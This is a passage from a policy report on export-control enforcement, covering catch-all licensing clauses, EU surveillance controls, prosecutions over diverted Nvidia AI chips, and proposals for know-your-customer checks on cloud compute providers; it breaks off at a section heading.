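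The tax and customs authority settles more cases than it sends to court. In 2025 it offered four exporters settlements totalling about £4.3 million for unlicensed exports of military or dual-use goods. The government does not report whether any of these goods were unlisted.

Catch-all breaches are also less likely to come to light. In 2025, British exporters reported their own possible breaches 267 times, and the authorities sent 212 warning letters in response to such reports. A company that shipped a listed valve without a licence can blame a clerical mistake, but to report a catch-all breach it would have to admit that it knew or suspected what the buyer was doing, and few companies will volunteer that.

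British inspectors also would not normally visit a company that sells only unlisted goods and has never applied for a licence. They rated only a third of the companies they visited for the first time in 2025 as fully compliant, and about a quarter as non-compliant. Those ratings cover 78 companies, some of which were chosen because of risk or intelligence, and mostly concern the conditions of licences the companies already held.

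### Surveillance software and services

The EU's surveillance catch-all, Article 5 of the regulation, is the closest existing test of such a clause for software and services. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, gives services that trick a mobile network's servers into revealing a phone's location as an example of an unlisted product it might cover. Like a cloud provider, the seller of such a service may have no physical goods to ship.

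The EU's new surveillance controls at least include a duty to collect data, which Human Rights Watch (2026) names as one of their three main elements, along with the catch-all itself and a duty to consider the destination's human rights record. Member states reported 320 applications, 293 licences and 13 refusals for 2024, compared with 330 licences and 20 refusals for 2023.

The Commission's tables do not say how many applications concerned unlisted products, but they allow a rough upper limit:

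| Type of surveillance product | Applications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 11 |
| Other listed items | 4 |
| Not accounted for | 8 |

The first five rows all describe products on the EU list and add up to 312. If each application appears in only one row, at most eight of the 320 could have concerned unlisted products, and possibly none did. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore noticed that there were no applications for forensic or investigative tools, which the list does cover.

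This could mean that Europe sells very little unlisted surveillance technology of concern. It could also mean that sellers don't regard their products as surveillance tools, or don't know enough about their customers to have to notify anyone. Outsiders can't tell from the published data which of these explains it. The data also don't match products with countries, so although companies applied to sell to 71 destinations, including Egypt and Turkmenistan, outsiders can't tell what they wanted to sell to each one or whether officials agreed.

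By the end of 2024, after more than three years in force, the surveillance catch-all had produced almost no visible licensing activity. This may be because the list already covers the best-known products, such as phone-hacking software and interception systems, which makes it a somewhat unfair test of a catch-all. Even so, the record offers little support for the idea that sellers of software and services will come forward on their own.

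### Three cases with unusually good evidence

Governments have occasionally won cases that depended on what a supplier knew about a buyer. In three of the better-known cases, prosecutors had evidence they would not normally have.

In April 2003, the German company Optronic shipped 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes. The declared buyer was an aircraft manufacturer in China, but the tubes were bound for North Korea, and their dimensions suited the casings of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Authorities had the cargo taken off a French ship in Egypt. German officials had already told Optronic that the export needed a licence, but it shipped the tubes without one. A court in Stuttgart sentenced the owner to four years in prison in 2004. Because officials had warned the company, prosecutors did not have to show what it had worked out for itself, which is the hardest part of a catch-all case.

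In 1998 an IBM subsidiary that sold computers in Russia pleaded guilty to 17 export offences and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. It had supplied computers to Arzamas-16, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The US control list covered the faster computers of the time, so the case was not purely about unlisted goods. But the charge was that the company had reason to believe the machines would help with work on nuclear explosives, which was difficult to deny given the buyer. The case would have been much weaker if the buyer had been an unknown trading company in Moscow.

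The third case concerns an end-user control. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its supercomputers, which US officials linked to nuclear weapons simulation. An ordinary Chinese company could have bought most such tools without a licence. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the university under another name. Prosecutors had written evidence of a kind few companies leave, an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to use that name in English because the subject was "too sensitive".

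Both American companies pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a set of warning signs amounted to awareness of a high probability. In all three cases the authorities could also identify the true destination.

These are also prominent cases from three decades, and many smaller ones end in settlements that attract little attention. The prominent cases show that a conviction is possible, but not how often a supplier with the same knowledge goes unpunished.

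### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave investigators a rare chance to check export controls against physical evidence, by taking apart captured or crashed weapons and reading the manufacturers' names on the chips. In August 2022, researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, reported finding at least 450 types of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems. Only about 80 of those component types were subject to US export controls. The rest were largely ordinary electronics, which a military catch-all is supposed to cover.

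The EU's military catch-all had covered chips for Russian missiles since 2014, but components were still found in missile wreckage, which is evidence that the clause failed to stop them. It isn't evidence that the authorities failed to punish breaches, because the exporters may not have broken the law. Some parts were made before 2014, and others passed through several distributors, so the original manufacturer may not have known where they would end up.

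Western governments responded with much longer lists. They banned the export of many goods to Russia by customs code, whatever the buyer wanted them for. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed on a shared list of high-priority goods, which begins with common types of integrated circuit and had grown to 50 customs codes by 2024. According to the European Commission, three more EU sanctions packages in 2024 expanded the restrictions on advanced technology "in light of information from the battlefield" and targeted companies outside the EU that helped supply Russia's arms industry.

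There is some evidence that governments gave up on catch-alls because knowledge was too hard to prove. With a ban by customs code, a prosecutor has to show what the goods were and where they went, but doesn't have to prove that they were meant for a missile factory. An EU directive of April 2024 also requires member states to treat some sanctions breaches as crimes even if the exporter was only seriously negligent, at least for goods on the military and dual-use lists. Lawmakers would have had less need for this rule if intent had been easy to prove.

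But governments had other reasons for longer lists. They wanted to weaken the Russian economy and arms industry as a whole, which a clause about particular uses cannot do. Once investigators knew which parts were in the missiles, governments could list those parts by name. Customs officers could also search trade data for the codes of listed goods and spot sudden increases in shipments to Russia's neighbours. They could not search for sellers' suspicions in the same way, because no database records them.

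Governments also kept their catch-alls. Britain and the United States widened their military clauses within months of the invasion. When the British government reviewed its clause in 2025, it concluded that the export control system was effective at managing the risks of emerging technology, and that exporters needed more guidance on the military control. The government was judging its own system, but the review shows that officials wanted to keep the clause.

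The longer lists have not solved the problem. Russian buyers moved much of their trade to intermediaries in countries such as China, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukrainian investigators continued to find recent Western chips in missiles and drones. Since March 2024, EU exporters of the most sensitive goods have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. Diversion through a third country defeats a list much as it defeats a catch-all, because the exporter and the customs office see only the first buyer. A list works better than a catch-all when goods go directly to Russia, or when a distributor knows that they will go on to Russia but does not know how they will be used.

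Russia's experience is most useful as a comparison for goods that investigators can recover and identify. Investigators could put microchips on a list because they had found them in wreckage, but services and software seldom leave such evidence.

### Deterrence and quiet refusals

Counting convictions may be the wrong way to judge a catch-all clause. Its defenders can argue that it works mainly before a sale, when an exporter turns away a suspicious buyer or an official tells the exporter not to ship, and that a clause that deterred every violation would therefore produce no prosecutions.

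The British figures offer some support for this. The authorities blocked many sales of unlisted goods in 2025 without going to court, and prosecuting even a few of those cases could have taken years. Exporters also seem cautious. Britain processed about 15,000 applications for standard individual export licences that year, and 2,865 of them were for exports that turned out not to need a licence. Some of these exporters were probably unsure about the buyer, though others may have misread the control list.

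However, the government can refuse only exports that exporters apply for or that customs officers happen to stop. An exporter that asks for permission to sell to a doubtful customer is already behaving as the law intends. Refusing its application doesn't show whether a competitor is shipping without applying, and the refused buyer may still get the goods from that competitor.

How well a penalty deters companies depends on how likely they are to have to pay it. The four British settlement offers of 2025 averaged about £1.07 million. Suppose a company cares only about money and would make £100,000 from a forbidden sale. A 1 percent chance of an average settlement gives an expected cost of about £10,700, so the sale would still be profitable on average. The company would lose money on average only if the chance exceeded about 9 percent.

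In practice, managers can also go to prison, and banks may close a company's accounts. A large firm that depends on American technology could lose its supply, so it may refuse a buyer because of a rumour. A small trading company with few assets and a name it can change has much less to lose, which gives weapons buyers good reason to prefer it. The deterrence argument is therefore probably right about large manufacturers but much less convincing for the intermediaries that buy from them.

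Governments could audit a random sample of unlisted shipments to high-risk destinations, trace each one to its final user, and publish how many went to a forbidden use and how many of the sellers had ignored warning signs. This would give the first real estimate of undetected breaches of catch-all clauses. An easier step would be for the EU to count catch-all refusals separately from others, as Britain already does. The Commission began evaluating the whole regulation in June 2026 and could use the evaluation to ask member states for those numbers.

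## Enforcement of end-use rules on AI chips

The United States put advanced AI chips on its control list in October 2022 and has since brought a small number of cases about AI hardware. In most of them, prosecutors accuse someone of sending listed chips to China without a licence. One large settlement concerns sales to a customer on the Entity List. None of the cases described here punishes a supplier for selling chips or renting out machines that it knew would be used to train an AI model.

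BIS has to prove more to impose a civil penalty under a catch-all clause than under a list-based rule. In a list-based case, it normally has to show only that an item needed a licence for its destination and that the exporter had none. Under a catch-all clause, it must also prove the supplier's knowledge, because the licence requirement depends on that knowledge. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted wilfully, which usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

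### Cadence and the renamed customer

The Cadence settlement of July 2025 is an end-user case, because the company's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying chip-design tools to the National University of Defense Technology after BIS put the university on the Entity List. BIS (2025) counted 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, covering exports worth $45.3 million. It added two more violations because Cadence later let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely linked chip company.

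The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that, on the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would need licences. Employees of the subsidiary later installed equipment on the university's campus and hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. This concealment did not protect Cadence, which admitted to exporting with "knowledge or reason to know" of the real end-user.

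The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalty to $95 million. The two agencies credited part of each payment against the other, which left a total of just over $140 million, about three times the exports' value of $45.3 million. Software costs little to copy, so most of that value may have been profit. If all of it was, a company that cared only about money would have expected to lose from the exports only if it put the chance of paying such a penalty above 32 percent.

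Once the university was on the Entity List, Cadence needed a licence to sell to it whatever the purpose of the sale, so the government did not have to prove what the university designed with the tools. The plea agreement still required a judge's approval, and the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) listed no sentence when the department last updated it that September.

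### Prosecutions over listed chips

The chip-diversion cases of 2025 and 2026 follow a similar pattern. A buyer of listed chips misrepresents who the real customer is, and intermediaries send the chips on to China.

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with the help of more than $50 million in transfers from China. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen over the scheme, and authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash.

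The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the government's announcement of charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, who formerly ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, who worked as a contractor. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) values the technology at about $2.5 billion. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, explains that this is the value of the servers sold to a firm in Southeast Asia, which then forwarded $510 million worth to China.

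Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

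In another case, the Justice Department alleges that in October 2023 one of three conspirators ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, intending them for China. The deal had apparently collapsed by February 2024, and The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro had tipped off the authorities. Only 600 of the servers contained a listed chip that needed a licence for China. The other 150 presumably did not need a licence, so selling them would have been illegal only if the seller had known of a use or user covered by another clause.

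| Case | Type of rule | Value at issue | Main steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | End-user | $45.3 million in exports | Plea agreement and civil settlement, July 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | List-based | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas, October 2025; two other men charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | List-based | $3.89 million in payments | Charges from November 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | List-based | $2.5 billion sold, $510 million forwarded to China | Charges, March 2026; one guilty plea |
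| The Thai order | List-based | $170 million, deal not completed | Three people charged |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | List-based | Over $300 million | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

According to Dennis, the Tampa case began with 400 A100s exported through Malaysia and Thailand. The Earthmade case is the newest, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the goods as high-end servers with listed Nvidia components. Dennis puts the total for four of the cases at about $974 million, a figure that mixes the value of goods with payments received.

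The offences described in these prosecutions consist of sending listed chips to China without a licence, and they would be the same whatever the buyers planned to use the chips for. A Justice Department court filing in Texas does cite section 744.23 of the export rules, which also contains the supercomputer clause, but it does so when introducing the chip controls of October 2022.

Knowledge still matters in list-based cases, because an exporter can be wrong about where goods will end up. EconoTimes describes shipments that left Los Angeles with paperwork that appeared valid, since it named Malaysia or Singapore and exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. To convict the exporter in such a case, prosecutors have to show that it knew the goods would continue to China. BIS's November 2026 rule makes convictions easier for future shipments, because most exports of listed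 chips to those two countries now need a licence even if the chips stay there.

Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Singapore has charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In an earlier case, in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end-user. A fraud charge doesn't depend on any export control, so in principle it could apply to unlisted chips if the buyer lied to get them.

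### Why end-use cases are missing

BIS's May 2025 policy statement gave the agency a basis for punishing someone who knowingly supplied chips for training a weapons or military-intelligence model. No penalty in the cases above relies on that statement, partly because prosecutors have had easier charges available. If someone sends H100s to China under a false description, the government doesn't also need to prove what a model trained on them was for.

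Investigations also take time. Cadence's last violation was in February 2021, and the settlement came more than four years later. At that pace, a supplier that ignored the policy statement in mid-2025 might not face a penalty until late 2029. But Hsu pleaded guilty only five months after the last shipments in the Houston case, so a long delay is not inevitable. For now, the absence of end-use penalties is weak evidence about whether BIS could win such a case.

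The kind of evidence used in the existing cases would also be harder to find in an end-use case. False descriptions and false customer names help prosecutors prove wilfulness because an honest exporter doesn't need them. But a company selling unlisted chips to a tenant that appears to be civilian can describe the goods and the buyer accurately and still ship without a licence, so there may be no false paperwork.

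### A year of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries

A supplier can also know all the facts about a customer but misunderstand the law. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) concerns one such confusion, which lasted about a year.

From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to send listed AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a company in Malaysia. For upper-tier chips such as the H100, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made this requirement part of a new worldwide licence requirement in another section of the export rules. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

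An exporter that looked up the law after that would have found the licence requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies in text that came from the Diffusion Rule. It could have concluded that BIS no longer enforced that requirement, and that it could sell H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. On May 31, 2026, in response to questions, BIS said that the 2023 requirement still applied to such sales. BIS reasoned that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover the requirement, which was older than that rule.

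BIS has the stronger legal argument. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement only for upper-tier chips, so the exporters' reading would have required a licence to sell a Chinese subsidiary the weaker listed chips but not the stronger ones. A careful lawyer should have doubted that BIS intended this. Still, BIS took a year to correct the misunderstanding. It also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, which suggests that it expected some of these chips to be in use already. BIS did not say how many exporters, if any, had sold without a licence.

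Suppose an exporter sold 1,000 H100s to such a subsidiary in December 2025 and knew about the Chinese parent. BIS could still seek a civil penalty, because a mistake about the law is not normally a defence, though it can reduce the penalty. A criminal case would be much harder, because the exporter could cite BIS's own announcement, and perhaps a lawyer's letter, as evidence that it did not act wilfully. That argument would be weak for a sale in June 2026, because BIS had published its answer by then.

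The confusion may also have affected what exporters learned about their customers. An exporter that thinks Chinese ownership no longer matters has less reason to ask who owns a data centre. If it doesn't ask, it may never find the facts that would point to a military user, and prosecutors would struggle to show that it deliberately avoided finding out. A catch-all clause therefore works less well when exporters are unsure about the ordinary rules, because much of the knowledge it depends on comes from checks made for those rules.

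The 2023 requirement also has a geographical gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and that some later leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Under BIS's guidance, the requirement applies to destinations outside the United States, so it does not cover the first sale to such a company within the country. It could cover a later shipment only if the new recipient also had a Chinese parent.

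### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer, and US authorities suspect that it helped to move some of Nvidia's chips to China. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Justice Department had announced charges by early December 2026. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a report by The Information that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips went to Chinese companies despite the controls. That would be many times the total in the prosecutions above.

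The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports a chronology that the two departments published on November 16. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

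Which rule Megaspeed may have broken depends on facts that are not yet public. If it sent listed chips to China without a licence, the case falls under the list-based controls. If it had a Chinese ultimate parent, the 2023 licence requirement, an end-user control, covered even deliveries to Singapore or Malaysia. If it was independent of China, kept the chips in Southeast Asia and only rented them to Chinese developers, the rental would have been lawful before November 2026 unless someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Only this last scenario would test the end-use rules, and Megaspeed would have its strongest defence there.

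Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) describes his defence as a claim that Nvidia did not know, and reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told the company.

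Those letters could matter most in the dispute. If they contained a warning about Megaspeed, Nvidia had to investigate before selling to it again, and BIS could infer knowledge if Nvidia sold without investigating. Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The relationship matters under the export rules only if Huang learned something through it about where the chips were going, and a personal connection to a customer is not itself evidence that he did.

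The government's own conduct is also in question. Yildirim summarises a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS in late summer 2025 to ask about the case. BIS staff were then reportedly restricted in their investigation and had to send all requests to Nvidia through the agency's head. The Justice Department also reportedly asked BIS to pause its own case, which can be a normal step when prosecutors take over. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its export restrictions list on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the agents' visit. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

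Officials had suspicions about Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025. How well official warnings worked in this case depends largely on what the government told Nvidia during that time.

### BIS's staff and inspections

BIS is a small agency for the amount of trade it supervises. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion, more than ten times the 2026 budget. BIS had fewer than 600 staff in 2024, including those who write rules and process licences, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, only one of those officers covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

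These officers and other staff carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether the goods are there and are used as promised. BIS made about 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, covering every kind of controlled item from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. AI chips are easier to check than many of these goods in one respect, because a large shipment goes into a few buildings that need a lot of power.

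A site visit can also fail to detect diversion. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's premises, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China. They also allege that the conspirators prepared to deceive Commerce Department inspectors that December.

Even an honest end-use check mainly rules out physical diversion. To learn who uses the chips and what models they train, BIS would need the operator's contracts, payment records and usage logs, and staff who can interpret them. With so few officers abroad, it would probably struggle to examine the tenants of hundreds of data centres.

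### How many chips reached China

CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied heavily on press reports, and nobody knows what share of the smuggling those reports cover.

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak. If all the diverted chips were H100s and one developer had them together, the same run would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips, the low end of that range, and three weeks with 140,000, the high end. The chips are spread among many buyers, so the total overstates what any single developer can train.

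In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in the three months after Washington tightened controls on the H20. The figure is based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and includes only transactions its reporters could document.

The court cases give another low figure. The Thai order comes to about $227,000 a server, or $28,000 a chip if each server held eight. At that price, Dennis's $974 million corresponds to roughly 34,000 chips, spread over several years and including some that never arrived. The Information's $7.5 billion would correspond to about 265,000 chips, but the true number is probably smaller because newer chips cost more. Some of those chips may also have gone to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. If either CNAS's median estimate or The Information's report is roughly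 right, prosecutions so far cover a minority of the diverted chips.

### Overseas compute and the November 2026 rule

The controls appear to have some effect despite smuggling on this scale. The Financial Times found Chinese buyers paying about 50 percent more than the American price for servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. If the controls were easy to evade, competition among sellers should have brought that premium down. Buyers of smuggled chips also struggle to get repairs and support from the manufacturer.

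The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computing power in overseas data centres. The expected delay suggests that Moonshot could not easily replace foreign chips with domestic ones.

But the report is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which the November 2026 rule doesn't impose. The rule doesn't cover unlisted chips or rentals below 12 million TPP, and BIS can license larger rentals. Moonshot may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, such as winning government support or a larger share of domestic chips. A developer that waits longer also benefits from better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, waiting another six months reduces it by about 40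 percent.

The larger doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. The data centres are abroad, and only their operators know how much computing power each customer uses. BIS's main threat is to cut off future chips, which is a weak deterrent for an operator that has already filled its data centre and has one rich Chinese customer. The rule also depends on customers truthfully disclosing their ultimate parent company, and the diversion cases show that some buyers lie about their identity.

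BIS has some advantages. It has to prove the size of a contract and the location of the customer's headquarters, which invoices and company registers usually record. A few manufacturers supply nearly all the listed chips, and the collapse of the Thai order shows that they can help when they notice something wrong. The manufacturers have also had more to lose since the Senate hearings. The first real evidence on compliance should come by February 17, 2027, when operators with existing Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence. If very few apply, either such customers are rare or the operators do not expect BIS to catch them.

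## Could knowledge-triggered licensing reach frontier training?

The November 2026 rule covers only listed chips, so a Chinese developer can still rent any number of unlisted ones abroad. A true catch-all for frontier training would require a licence for any chip or rented machine, however slow, if the supplier knew that the customer wanted it for such a run. The argument that this could work has five premises:

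1. The developer depends on a supplier that the law can reach.
2. The supplier knows what the computing power is for, or can find out.
3. The law names frontier training as a controlled use.
4. The licensing office can tell dangerous training from harmless work.
5. Authorities find and punish breaches often enough to deter suppliers.

If all five are true, officials can decide about a frontier run before it begins. Whether they are true depends largely on who is training. A developer training on imported chips in a Malaysian data centre is in a very different position from one that uses several cloud providers, one that uses Chinese chips in China, or an American laboratory that trains in the United States.

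### A supplier within reach

Few developers make their own chips, and American rules reach most of the companies that do. Even large Chinese firms depend on foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, as of the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Many rent more computing power abroad. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 78 days at 40 percent of their peak performance.

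Rental also gives a government lasting control over access to chips. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that a manufacturer has little control over a chip after delivery, while a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time.

Using this dependence tends to reduce it. Tan warns that cloud controls could lead Beijing to speed up its own chip production and persuade data centres in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips. The United States might also lose information, because its intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese developers from American clouds but much less from a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the company had finished a gigawatt site containing only Chinese chips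 and switched part of it on.

But China's chip supply is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A major limit is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The premise looks safe for most developers for several years. It is weakest for a government that can gather its chips in one place, since a single frontier training run needs only a small part of a country's chips.

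Washington can also pressure countries whose companies ignore its rules. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on their own chip purchases. The threat may keep foreign data centres within reach of US controls for now, but it gives their governments another reason to want a different supplier.

### Making suppliers find out

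A manufacturer that sells 196,000 chips to one site will usually learn something about the buyer's plans, because the two have to agree on delivery dates and cooling. A cloud provider knows how many chips it has rented out, but it normally doesn't read its customers' programs or data. Under the current knowledge standards, a provider that sees no warning signs has little reason to ask what the chips are being used for. Several proposals would therefore require suppliers to collect that information.

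Banks already have such a duty, called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending it to companies that rent out AI chips. The scheme would apply once a customer's total number of operations passed a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. The provider would then have to verify the customer's registration and real owners, ask for a general description of the project and report high-risk cases to the government. Cloud firms bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the number of operations from the bill. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reaches it without passing the checks.

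The US government proposed something similar in January 2024. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) outlines a requirement for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a second duty, to report any transaction with a foreign person that the provider knew "could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. As in the export rules, a provider that was aware of a high probability of this would count as knowing. The proposal thus came close to attaching a knowledge trigger to training itself, although providers would only have had to report the transaction and could have proceeded without permission.

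The Commerce Department took comments on the rule until April 2024 but did not complete it, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that the training reports were based on. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021 that remains in force, so the department could still finish that part of the rule. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argued again for such checks in 2026, noting that both administrations had proposed them.

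A provider that has verified a customer's identity may still not know what the customer is computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a provider could learn about a customer's computing without opening its files. Billing records show the number of chips and hours, which set an upper limit on the size of any run. Other measurements help identify the type of work, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data between them in regular patterns and sends little to the outside world. The researchers interviewed six cloud providers and learned that companies often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

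Automatic classification is promising but unproven. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program used measurements from the chips to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low if few jobs are frontier training. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year and ten of them are frontier training. A classifier that is 95 percent accurate on both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one flagged job in six would be frontier training. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing their answers with the measurements and investigating doubtful cases.

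Some newer chips have a protected area, called a "trusted execution environment", in which a customer could prove a particular fact about its work, such as the number of operations, without revealing its data. The H100 has one, but as of 2024 developers had not yet shown that it could support this kind of proof in ordinary commercial use.

A chip registry would cover hardware that developers buy instead of renting. Sellers would report every sale and resale, so officials could see if one buyer had collected 5,000 chips through ten distributors. Heim and colleagues recommend a registry of cutting-edge chips to check whether cloud companies have declared all their clusters. A registry for unlisted chips would need a different limit, or it would include gaming cards and phones. Governments could restrict it to data-centre chips and to buyers whose total TPP exceeds a set amount.

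A sceptic would be partly right to object that these schemes give up on the catch-all idea, because size is the real trigger if a provider must question every customer above a certain size, and customers can lie. But the threshold triggers only questions, so governments can set it much lower than a licensing threshold without holding up many harmless sales.

Prosecutors could also use a signed statement about training plans that turned out to be false, as they relied on false paperwork in the smuggling cases.

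### Naming the use

No EU or US clause names frontier training, but lawmakers could add it more easily than they could change any of the other conditions. They have precedents in the US nuclear clause, which covers some civilian fuel plants, and in the supercomputer clause, which applies even to a machine used only for weather forecasting. BIS argued similarly in November 2026 that large amounts of computing power can train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation, and it did not make the licence requirement depend on whether the customer intends any of these uses.

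BIS could probably add frontier training to its rules for exports and transfers abroad, but Congress would have to act before it could cover rentals inside the United States. In the EU, Article 4 covers only weapons and military uses, so lawmakers would have to amend the regulation or leave the matter to member states under Article 9.

Defining the covered end use is harder. A salesperson cannot apply a term like "dangerous model", and a limit on training operations has the weaknesses of every per-run threshold. Still, a limit on use is harder to avoid than a limit on chips. Nvidia could redesign a chip and sell Chinese customers much of the same capability under a new name, but a developer can stay under a limit on operations only by training with fewer of them or lying about the number.

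Distillation remains a gap. A clause could count the operations a developer uses to generate its own training examples, but it could hardly count those another company used to train the teacher model years earlier.

### Telling dangerous training from harmless work

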